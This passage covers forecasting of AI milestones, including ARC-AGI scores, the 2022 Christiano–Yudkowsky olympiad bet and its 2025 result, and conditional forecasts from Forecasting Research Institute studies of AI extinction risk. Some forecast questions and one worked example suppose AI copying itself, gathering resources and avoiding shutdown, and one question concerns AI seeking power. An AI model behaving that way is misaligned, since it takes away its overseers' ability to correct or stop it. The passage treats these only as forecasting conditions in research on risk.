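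OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the higher score and describes the benchmark as saturated. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) disagrees, attributing the score to the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued for the adapted setup, reporting its effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained.

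Which score is better depends on what the test is meant to measure. A person doesn't forget her reasoning after every move, so the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer. The standard harness makes it easier to compare developers, because all models play under the same conditions. Constantin's title is too strong, because the adapter can't explain how the best score on the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. But a milestone question about a score of 90% would have resolved Yes in September with the adapter and would still be open with the standard harness.

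How a model gets its answers is also evidence of what its score measures. Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching people take a test, since a mathematics exam measures something other than mathematical ability if most mistakes come from misreading the questions. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking its position. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Both findings support the view that it figured out how the games worked.

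It is less clear whether the ability extends further. Research & Development World reports ARC Prize's caution that saturating the benchmark doesn't prove AGI, because the games are bounded and deterministic, unlike open-ended work. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, was impressed too, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he called robustness the key question and expected many problems with open-ended tasks. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work and had published no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work. Someone who accepts ARC Prize's definition of AGI should give the 99.9% score more weight than someone who accepts OpenAI's.

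### Moved goal or corrected measure

The ARC benchmark has had three versions in seven years, so it is easy to accuse ARC Prize of changing the standard for success. Its researchers present each version as a measure of what AI still lacks, then replace it with a harder one once AI systems master it. A forecaster who correctly predicted that the first version would fall by 2025 could fairly complain that the result now counts for little. If every fall leads to a new test, it is hard to see what result could show that the gap has closed.

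The case for a corrected measure is that the construct stayed the same while the instrument improved. In Cronbach and Meehl's comparison, people first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot, and later trusted them over their own skin. ARC Prize still defines AGI in terms of efficient learning, and people can solve every game in the third version of its benchmark. Chollet also didn't wait for systems to beat the later versions before denying that a pass would prove AGI.

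o3's results support this side. If the first version had measured a general ability to learn new things, a model that did well on it should also have done well on similar but harder puzzles, but o3 scored 3% on those. The model that OpenAI released to the public was not the one that had scored 87.5%, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Still, Cronbach and Meehl warn that when two tests of one construct disagree, the disagreement alone can't show whether the old test, the new test or the construct itself is at fault.

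A researcher can also consistently treat failure on a test as strong evidence against generality and success as weak evidence for it. Suppose a general system has a 99% chance of passing one version of the test and a system that isn't general has a 50% chance. A pass then favours generality by only about 2 to 1, while a failure counts against it by about 50 to 1. A researcher with these numbers could truthfully say in 2023 that failure ruled out AGI and in 2025 that success didn't establish it.

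But weak evidence adds up. If the three versions were independent, passing all of them would be nearly 8 times as likely for a general system as for one that isn't, enough to raise a 10% belief in generality to about 46%. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss each fall separately and keep the belief at 10%. But if developers prepare for each version once they have seen it, and a system that isn't general then has a 90% chance of passing each time, three passes raise the same 10% belief only to about 13%.

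The argument over whether the goals were moved therefore depends largely on how likely a system that isn't general was to pass. The low scores at each launch can't settle this, because ARC Prize designs every new version to expose what current AI can't do. A fairer test would use tasks that people find easy, chosen without first checking how AI does on them. If the leading models did well on it at launch, the fall of the earlier versions would look more like evidence of general ability. If they again scored near zero, their success on those versions would look more like the result of preparation.

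## Paired questions: the mathematical olympiad bet

In a paired question, a forecaster predicts whether or when AI will reach a milestone and says what reaching it would show. Giving both answers before anyone knows the outcome leaves her less free to choose whatever interpretation suits her after a benchmark falls.

The most direct way to pair questions is to ask forecasters for the probability of the milestone and for their new probability of some further claim if it happens. A pair can also consist of an easier and a harder version of one event, such as a gold medal and a perfect score. A forecaster who gives 40% to gold and 35% to a perfect score expects a system that is good enough for gold to have few weak spots, while one who gives 40% and 2% expects it to fail at something. Another kind of pair covers whether an event will happen and how, for example whether a medal will go to a program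 built only for mathematics or to a general-purpose model.

In 2022, Paul Christiano recorded a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by stating how the outcome would change his beliefs and by including a harder version of the event.

### How they arrived at the olympiad

Christiano is an AI safety researcher who competed in the 2008 IMO. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. They disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected years of visible economic change first, while Yudkowsky thought there might be little warning.

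In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a prediction that could test their disagreement. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world ended. The olympiad had the advantage of taking place every July.

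At first glance, Christiano thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. He became less confident after looking at past problems and the scores needed for medals. Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gives an 8% chance of an AI winning gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 and a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at one of them. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question, put the chance of gold at 16% or higher. Other forecasters' median date for the first AI gold moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

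The two men forecast slightly different events. Both started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal by AI researchers that required developers to publish their system's code before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his forecast as a more than 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano was forecasting a system built before the contest. In a 2025 comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he wrote that he would have gone up to about 10% if developers had been given until December to attempt that year's problems.

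For the harder question in the pair, Christiano set a rule in advance for choosing the hardest problem, to avoid arguing about it afterwards. It would be problem 6, the last on the paper, unless that problem was of a type that is easier for machines, in which case it might be problem 3. One commenter thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem than to win gold, because the rule could pick a problem that is easy for a computer. Problem 3 in 2005, for instance, has a one-line proof with a suitable algebra tool.

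A former jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a similar contest, thought gold was much the easier of the two because programs could solve geometry problems and many equations with calculations that take too long for people. The commenter wrote that in a year like 2015, a dedicated program might score 35 of the 42 points and still be nowhere near solving the final combinatorics problem. Another commenter suggested asking about all six problems instead. That would have made a cleaner pair, since anyone who solves all six also wins gold.

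### What Christiano said gold would show

Christiano wrote that an AI winning gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He also thought a gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a sudden jump from modest AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. He presented these figures as rough, but they are precise enough to use in calculations.

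In odds, 25% is 1 to 3 and 40% is 2 to 3, so the likelihood ratio is two. He was treating gold as twice as probable in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2040 as in one where it doesn't. With his 8% for gold overall, those probabilities are 12.8% and 6.4%.

The same numbers determine what he should have concluded from a failure. His 25% has to be the average of his probabilities after gold and after no gold, weighted by the chance of each:

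0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x

Solving for x gives 0.237, so four years without a gold medal should have lowered his probability of transformative AI by 2040 to about 23.7%. If he had planned to stay at 25% after a failure, his overall probability would already have been 26.2%, not 25%.

| Claim | Before | After gold | After no gold (implied) | Likelihood ratio of gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% | 2.0 |
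| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28.3% | 2.3 |

The failures count for so little because he expected them. A forecaster who gives an event an 8% chance already thinks it is 92% likely not to happen.

Christiano also described the bet's limits, three years before anyone could use its result in a debate. He saw it mainly as a check on his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He expected it to provide little evidence about whether extrapolating trends works, since automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, or about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had invested in this one. He thought other questions would bear on those issues, but he and Yudkowsky hadn't found one on which they disagreed. The bet therefore left much of their original argument untested.

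The post gives only Christiano's conclusions. Without a matching list from Yudkowsky, readers could not tell whether four years of failure would have changed his views at all.

### Epistemic credit

The result would also be evidence about the forecasters. Christiano wrote that if AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one bit of "epistemic credit". This credit is the base-2 logarithm of the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. For gold, the ratio is 0.16/0.08 = 2, which gives one bit. Without gold, it is 0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.095, so Christiano would get about 0.13 bit, which he rounded to an eighth.

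Despite the unequal amounts, each man should have expected to come out ahead by his own probabilities. Christiano saw a 92% chance of gaining 0.13 bit and an 8% chance of losing one bit, for an average gain of 0.04 bit. Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.05 bit. One commenter converted the credit into money. If both start with 1,000 units, Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. Yudkowsky ends up with twice as much as Christiano if an AI wins gold, and Christiano ends up about 8% ahead if none does.

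"At least 16%" can't be scored this way because it isn't a single probability. Christiano invited Yudkowsky, in a post and by email, to name a higher number, which would have earned him more credit if AI won gold and lost him more if it didn't. Christiano then treated the forecast as exactly 16%. A commenter who forecast 30% took a bigger risk. Scored against Christiano's 8%, that forecast stood to gain 1.9 bits if AI won gold and lose 0.39 bit if it didn't.

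Christiano originally added that if Yudkowsky won, someone who had trusted both men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Another commenter objected that a factor of 1.05 was more accurate, since neither man had put much work into the forecast. Christiano moved the passage to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable to change one's mind very little, because people already had other evidence about both men and the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each.

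This credit doesn't depend on what a gold medal implies about AI. Yudkowsky would have earned the same bit even if Christiano had said he would learn nothing about transformative AI from one.

### A medal and how it was won

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Greg Burnham, writing for Epoch AI (2025), considered both whether an AI would win a medal and how it would do so. His main example was AlphaProof, a Google system that writes proofs in Lean, a language a computer can check. Together with a separate geometry program, it had solved four of the six problems in 2024. Assuming Google published a result, Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold in 2025 and a 5% chance of impressing him with its creativity.

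The gap between them came from how AlphaProof had solved the hardest problem of 2024, which was about functions with a certain property. Where a person would prove one general fact about such functions after another, AlphaProof applied the property repeatedly until it had a long case-by-case proof that was correct but that nobody would want to read. Burnham thought most mathematicians would consider this approach a dead end for interesting problems. AlphaProof had failed on two combinatorics problems that did not seem solvable this way. Almost all of his 70% came from the chance that the 2025 exam would contain at most one hard problem of that kind.

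By his estimates, a gold medal would be weak evidence of creativity. Even if every creative performance won gold, learning that AlphaProof had won gold would raise the chance of creativity from 5% to at most about 7% (0.05 / 0.70).

Burnham also gave a 60% chance that at least one general-purpose language model would solve three problems. He gave only 5% to a language model finding a creative solution or solving problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest on each day. He then set out what the possible results would mean:

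| Result | What Burnham thought it would show |
|---|---|
| No better than earlier scores | Perhaps no progress, or perhaps unusually hard problems |
| AlphaProof wins gold by long calculation | Possibly nothing new |
| A language model wins silver or gold | Better proof writing, useful to mathematicians but not clearly to others |
| A creative solution | A new mathematical ability, and progress towards wider usefulness |

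Sorting solutions into creative and uncreative takes judgement. Burnham proposed comparing them with those in the organisers' guide for graders. The 2024 guide had seven solutions to the problem AlphaProof had solved by grinding it out, and none resembled AlphaProof's. He admitted that he recognised a "grind it out" solution partly by intuition.

### The results of July 2025

The Google and OpenAI models each scored 35 of 42, with full marks on problems 1 to 5 and nothing on problem 6. Google's systems had scored 28 the year before, when they had days instead of hours to solve the problems. Official IMO graders marked Google's proofs, and Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score. OpenAI, which hadn't entered officially, had three former medallists grade its proofs.

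Manifold's market on the bet had been as high as about 85%, according to commenters on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), and had fallen to around 40% by the time of the contest. It jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. Christiano then confirmed the result, which won Yudkowsky his bit, and the market resolved Yes. Neither company had published its system's code beforehand, but Christiano's judging rules no longer required that, only a credible public announcement about a system built before the contest.

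Problem 6 was a combinatorics problem, so it was the hardest by Christiano's rule, and the event he had given a 4% chance didn't happen. The result closely matched the former jury member's warning about 35 points and an unsolved combinatorics problem. AI solved a whole paper a year later, in July 2026, when a model from the Chinese company RedNote got full marks, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

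Christiano got no credit for the hardest problem because Yudkowsky had never given a probability for it. If Yudkowsky had said 8%, for example, Christiano would have gained only about 0.06 bit.

Burnham's forecasts are harder to score. Google won gold with a language model, so his 70% and 5% forecasts about AlphaProof can't be scored. But the company Harmonic solved the same five problems with a system that writes formal proofs, much as he had expected AlphaProof to. He also gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve at least three problems, and Google's solved five.

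His 5% forecast came true as well, on a literal reading, because the language models solved problem 3. But that problem turned out to be unusually easy. More than 15% of the contestants solved it, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. When Epoch AI published Burnham's review of the proofs, it used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. Higher numbers mean harder problems:

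| Problem | Rating | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Replaced a simple geometric insight with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | Worked through a long geometry calculation |
| 3 | 25 | Tried the obvious substitutions, which settle the problem |
| 4 | 15 | Followed the usual case-by-case argument |
| 5 | 15 | Followed the straightforward route |
| 6 | 50 | Failed to find the right answer |

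Since 2000, only one other paper had had five of its six problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems had been rated as high as 50. Almost every problem on the 2025 paper was either easy enough for existing systems or too hard for any of them. Burnham had used problems 3 and 6 as a checkable proxy for creativity, but that year problem 3 was a poor one. Readers could see this because he had also said what he really wanted to know. If he had only forecast "5% for problem 3 or 6", the result would have looked like a breakthrough that he had missed.

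### What people concluded

Burnham thought the main gain was in reliability. The models could submit only one proof per problem, written in a form that software can't check automatically, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. He had already said that a medal for a language model would show something close to this, so he could fairly deny that he was playing the result down after the fact.

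Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, called the same proofs "genuinely creative". If a pair of questions depends on how a solution is classified, both sides therefore need to agree on a judge, and preferably on some examples, before the contest starts.

Companies also said that general methods had produced the result, which mattered to people who would have been unimpressed by a medal for a specialised program. OpenAI said it had done very little work specific to the olympiad. Google said it had trained its model on theorem-proving data and supplied past solutions and general hints. Marcus, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, objected that nobody outside OpenAI had yet seen direct evidence of the model's generality. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company hadn't disclosed in advance. He pointed out that human contestants would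 do far better if they could spend several days on each problem, work as a team, or withdraw silently after a bad attempt.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, found the result "obviously immensely impressive". In a statement quoted by Willison, he denied that it put an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, clearly on the horizon, though a proof made with AI followed in November 2026. He reasoned that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years and requires long-term planning. He allowed that some or all of the obstacles might soon disappear. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled arriving at Cambridge with an olympiad gold medal and being no help to the research mathematicians there. He called it a big open question whether skill at contest problems would develop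 into skill at research.

Litt and Buzzard gave no numbers, so we can't tell how far apart they were from each other or from Christiano. Litt's statement is compatible with a likelihood ratio of either one or three, since an event can be strong evidence for something and still leave it unlikely.

Some readers said they had learned nothing because they had expected the medal. One commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* wrote that the headline was no update "for anyone paying attention". Others replied that the market had stood at about 40%, so many people who were paying attention had been unsure.

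Probability theory supports part of the commenter's point. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the event can multiply her probability of anything else by at most 1/p:

P(S|A) = P(S and A) / P(A) ≤ P(S) / P(A)

If a forecaster gave the medal a 95% chance, its arrival can raise the probability of another belief by at most about a twentieth of its value. At 40%, it could multiply that probability by up to 2.5. At Christiano's 8%, the limit was 12.5, and he chose 1.6. The size of the update within that limit depends on more than how surprising the medal was. The commenter also considered it weak evidence, however surprising, because the problems needed only routine techniques and the date depended on how hard developers tried.

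Christiano's own update is hard to work out because he had given no number for the outcome that occurred. AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, and he had written that in this case he would update in the same direction but somewhat less. Any probability of transformative AI between 25% and 40% would fit that description.

By July 2025 the 25% was also more than three years old. In his comment before the contest, Christiano said that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that by then many people gave transformative AI a 40% chance by dates like 2029 rather than 2040. Many developments had changed their minds, so nobody could tell how much of the change was due to the medal.

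Part of the gold medal's effect should also have come before the medal itself. Suppose the silver-level result of July 2024 had raised Christiano's probability of gold from 8% to 50% and given him no other evidence about transformative AI. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 should then have risen to about 32%, halfway between 23.7% and 40%. The gold medal a year later would have added only the last eight points. In 2022 he had said that he would make none of these updates for a silver. That makes sense if he meant a silver with no gold to follow, but it doesn't fit July 2024, when a gold could still follow.

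### A bet on five pictures

The blogger Scott Alexander made a bet on a precisely defined event, but he and his opponent hadn't agreed on what the event would show. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could capture the general feel of a request but couldn't reliably arrange the objects in it, such as a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. Alexander expected a slightly better language model to fix most such failures. A commenter called Vitor thought the problem was much deeper. According to *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Vitor wrote that truly solving it "seems AI-complete", meaning as hard as building an AI that can do everything a person can.

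They bet $100 on whether an AI would draw at least three of five complicated scenes correctly by June 2025. Alexander claimed victory in September 2022 with pictures from Google's Imagen, but an independent evaluation found that he had not yet won. The Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) had a community prediction of 90% but resolved No. The next attempts, in January 2024, also fell short. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), Alexander announced a win with ChatGPT 4o.

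The scenes were specific enough for people to judge, though some details were open to argument. Evaluators at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had to decide whether an ambiguous request meant the cat should be wearing the top hat. They found that DALL-E 3 came close but still had trouble with bells on tails, foxes wearing lipstick and keys held in mouths. They expected Alexander to win by 2025 and asked how well the bet measured an AI's understanding of images.

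The bet couldn't resolve that question. If Vitor's remark was right and the five scenes captured the problem, then an AI with every human ability existed by the summer of 2025. Anyone who rejected that conclusion had to reject either the remark or the idea that the scenes captured the problem. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the specific terms but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to understand and construct wholes from their parts. Marcus had not been a party to the bet, so he had never agreed to treat five pictures as decisive.

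A paired question could have made the real disagreement explicit in 2022. Alexander and Vitor could each have forecast how many of fifty new scenes, as complicated as those in their bet, the winning system would draw correctly. Someone would have written the scenes after the win so that developers couldn't prepare for them. If Alexander had said 45 and Vitor 15, a few hours of drawing and marking would have shown which of them understood the first result better. Marcus might still have wanted a different kind of test, but he could have specified it and made his own forecast.

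### Promises that cost nothing

Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold, and he lost a bit of credit when it did. He also said that a gold would move his probability of transformative AI to 40%. That number put no credit at risk, and neither would 30% or 70%. A forecaster can announce a large update to seem open-minded, or a small one to protect a theory, and then update differently when the event happens.

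Someone could score the 40% forecast in 2040. If transformative AI has arrived, the Brier penalty will be 0.36, against 0.56 for a forecaster who stayed at 25%. If it hasn't, the penalties will be 0.16 and 0.06. But one result won't show whether two was the right likelihood ratio for the medal. Estimating that would take many pairs from the same forecaster, and few people have published even one.

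Checking whether forecasters update as they said they would is easier to arrange. They would have to restate their probability of the further claim just before the event and again just after it, so that three years of other news doesn't affect the comparison. This tests consistency rather than accuracy, and a forecaster may have good reasons to depart from her plan. For example, if she learned that the models had seen the olympiad problems beforehand, she should not make the update she had promised for a win without that advantage. But she would have to give her reason so that others could judge it.

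It also helps to choose a further claim that resolves soon. Christiano could have paired gold with whether an AI would prove a publishable new theorem within the following year, and both questions would have resolved by July 2026. Conditional markets go further by letting people bet money on the second question. However, claims that people can check soon tend to be further from what they care about, and a new theorem within a year is some distance from transformative AI by 2040.

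## Conditional forecasts: asking what follows from the event

A conditional forecast is a probability or estimate that assumes a stated event happens. Christiano, for example, gave a 40% chance of transformative AI if an AI won olympiad gold. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected such forecasts from groups of people for dozens of events, to find out which events would change their minds.

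### How the numbers fit together

P(S) is the average of P(S|A) and P(S|not A), weighted by P(A) and 1 − P(A), so any three of these four probabilities determine the fourth.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, which would raise her probability of catastrophe to 28%. By the same calculation that gave Christiano's 23.7%, her probability must fall to 15.7% if AI doesn't do this by then.

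If Alice had said 60% instead of 28%, her numbers would have been impossible. The probability of the event and the catastrophe both happening would have been 0.35 × 0.60, or 21%, more than the 20% she gave to a catastrophe overall. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) found that even skilled forecasters often made this mistake at first. Their survey software checked the arithmetic and prompted people to revise inconsistent answers.

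### Asking and betting

The simplest way to collect conditional forecasts is to ask forecasters for them directly. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains how users can link two existing questions, a "parent" that supplies the condition and a "child" that supplies the outcome. Forecasters answer the child question twice, once assuming that the parent resolves Yes and once assuming No. For example, Metaculus asked about Alphabet's decline if Microsoft's Bing did or didn't reach 5% of the search engine market. When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the half of the pair whose condition failed and scores the other half. The outcome can also be a number or a date, so forecasters can estimate when something will happen if a milestone is or isn't reached.

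A conditional market gets the same information from bets. It works like an ordinary prediction market on S, except that it cancels every trade and returns the money if A doesn't happen. Suppose a share costs 40 cents and a trader thinks S has a 60% chance if A happens. She expects to gain 20 cents if A happens, and she gets her 40 cents back if it doesn't, so she buys. The probability of A affects how likely the bets are to count but not the price at which a trader breaks even, so the price is an estimate of P(S|A). A separate market that cancels trades if A does happen gives an estimate of P(S|not A).

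### Choosing events that would change minds

Conditional forecasts also help question writers decide which milestones to ask about. Suppose a forecaster gives S a probability of 0.25 and can learn the answer to only one of two questions:

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Yes | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| P(S) after Yes | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| P(S) after No | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expected squared movement | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |

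The last row measures how far she should expect her belief to move. For question A, either answer moves it by 0.05, and 0.05² is 0.0025. For question B, there is a 0.1 chance of a movement of 0.45 and a 0.9 chance of a movement of 0.05:

0.1 × 0.45² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0225

Question B is nine times as informative as question A, although she is 90% sure that the answer to B will be No. Squaring the movements makes sense because the result equals the expected improvement in her Brier score for S. Her expected penalty is 0.1875 now, and it would fall to 0.1850 if she learned the answer to A or to 0.1650 if she learned the answer to B.

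A shorter formula gives the same results:

expected squared movement = P(A) × P(not A) × (P(S|A) − P(S|not A))²

The product of the first two factors is largest when the event has an even chance, and the last factor grows as the forecaster's two conditional beliefs move further apart. Question B has a smaller product of the first two factors, but its conditional beliefs differ by 0.50, against 0.10 for question A. An event can still be too unlikely to be worth asking about. If question B had only a 1% chance of Yes and a Yes still moved S to 0.70, its expected squared movement would be 0.0020, slightly less than question A's.

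Forecasting platforms tend to attract people to questions that are interesting in themselves or whose outcome is in real doubt. Neither quality ensures a large gap between P(S|A) and P(S|not A).

### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues looked for questions with large gaps by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters who had thought about risks from AI. The interviews took place between May 2022 and October 2023 and lasted about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a world population below 5,000. The interviewee then thought of events that would greatly raise this probability and had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030. After choosing the best one, the interviewee assumed that it had happened and looked for a further sign of danger by a later date, and then for another.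 The result was a conditional tree, a diagram that shows how the probability of extinction depends on whether each event happens. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions won $1,000.

Most interviewees named loose ideas, such as "major progress in interpretability". A separate team turned these into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic but unlikely events, so the team sometimes adjusted a threshold or dropped a condition to make a Yes more likely.

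In the first round, eight superforecasters who all thought extinction from AI very unlikely spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used their quick answers, and those of colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well, to choose questions for a longer survey. In that survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, and 11 worried experts each answered a few.

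The researchers measured informativeness with logarithms instead of squares, because a sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 0.2% has doubled her estimate but moved only 0.1 percentage points. They calculated how much each forecaster should expect her logarithmic score on extinction to improve once she knew the answer to a question, then divided this by the improvement she would expect from learning whether extinction will happen. The result ranges from 0% for a question whose answer wouldn't change her forecast to 100% for one whose answer would settle whether extinction will happen. On this scale, questions A and B from the example above get about 1.2% and 9%.

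For comparison, the researchers took ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. These are some of the average scores:

| Question | Origin | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response doesn't reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI keeps many people from their money, voting or moving freely by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
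| No AI by 2070 is both highly capable and aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence before 2040 | Platforms | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| A question about language models and chess | Platforms | 0.00% | not asked |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews nine times as informative on average as those from the platforms. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two kinds of question were equally informative. Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, those from the interviews were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

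Several of the platform questions that scored near zero were about what AI can do, such as playing chess, making films and understanding novels. This is consistent with people following milestones closely without expecting to learn much from them, at least about extinction. The same milestones might be far more informative about a nearer claim, such as whether AI will replace film crews.

The ninefold figure is uncertain. The researchers picked most of the interview questions because they did well in the first round, which relied partly on the same eight superforecasters, but picked the platform questions for popularity. One forecaster's answers also account for most of the 3.55% in the table. That forecaster gave AI a 0.5% chance of shutting many people out of ordinary life by 2030, but said this would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Those answers scored 25%, while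 the other seven forecasters averaged about 0.5%. Even if the whole group had averaged 0.5%, the interview questions would still be several times as informative as the platform questions.

The ratio also depends on whose beliefs the question is meant to change. For the experts, the question about parity with human intelligence was one of the most informative in the survey, and it came from a platform. The experts rated too few platform questions to show whether the interviews had produced better questions for people like them.

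McCaslin and colleagues then asked seven superforecasters about combinations of events, which the institute's earlier adversarial collaboration had left out. The superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of outcomes for four of the most informative events, and the probability of extinction in each case. The average probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. The group's average had risen from 0.25% to 0.94% since the main survey, because two people had raised their estimates about fourfold. News about AI or thinking through the scenarios may have changed their minds.

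### Two camps look for a crux

The adversarial collaboration had the harder aim of finding cruxes, questions whose answers would bring opponents closer together. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and the 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. In April 2023, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%.

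Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They read, argued on a forum and met opponents on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, both camps could explain the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. But the sceptics' median forecast had moved only to 0.12%, and the concerned group's to 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were starting to take notice of AI risk, rather than because of anything the sceptics had told them.

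Rosenberg and colleagues asked for conditional forecasts on several dozen possible cruxes. Most of the forecasts took about ten minutes each. Participants gave P(A) and P(S|A), and the researchers calculated P(S|not A). The best crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could, outside a laboratory, devise ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

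The table gives the medians for this question and four others, all about events by 2030. Each number is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't have to be consistent with each other, as one person's forecasts would.

| Event | Group | Chance of the event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
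| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | Concerned | 10% | 20% | 23.8% |
| | Sceptics | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI reaches a stated level of coding ability | Concerned | 65% | 25% | 16% |
| | Sceptics | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
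| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |

Even the answer to the best crux would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. A Yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but only from 0.1% to 1%. A No would slightly reassure the concerned participants, because AI would have improved for years without showing these dangerous abilities.

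The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree this much probably can't have a single strong crux, because if one existed they would already disagree less. This is true when both sides think the event is equally likely, as Forecasters 1 and 2 did, so they could not expect their gap to shrink. But a strong crux is possible if they disagree about how likely the event is. In an example from the full report, Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%, but both would go to 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't. Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, which accounts for nearly all of their disagreement about extinction. The participants found no crux like this for 2030 and disagreed mainly about what would follow from an event.

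The two camps, for example, gave similar probabilities to the coding milestone, and neither it nor the mathematics milestone would noticeably change the median sceptic's estimate. The median participant in either camp would have learned nothing from a third question, about whether AI would write published review articles and popular apps by itself. Both camps expected to learn little from such achievements, although people who debate AI often treat them as signs of how dangerous it will become. Most of these were quick forecasts, though, and some questions may have scored poorly because of their wording. Participants agreed that AI seeking power as a means to other goals would matter, yet a question about published demonstrations of this scored zero. One participant said such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

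For each camp, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. This is reasonable, because respected colleagues usually have a reason for doing so. But the question doesn't identify which events to look for. A government that wanted early warning of danger would need to know what had persuaded those colleagues.

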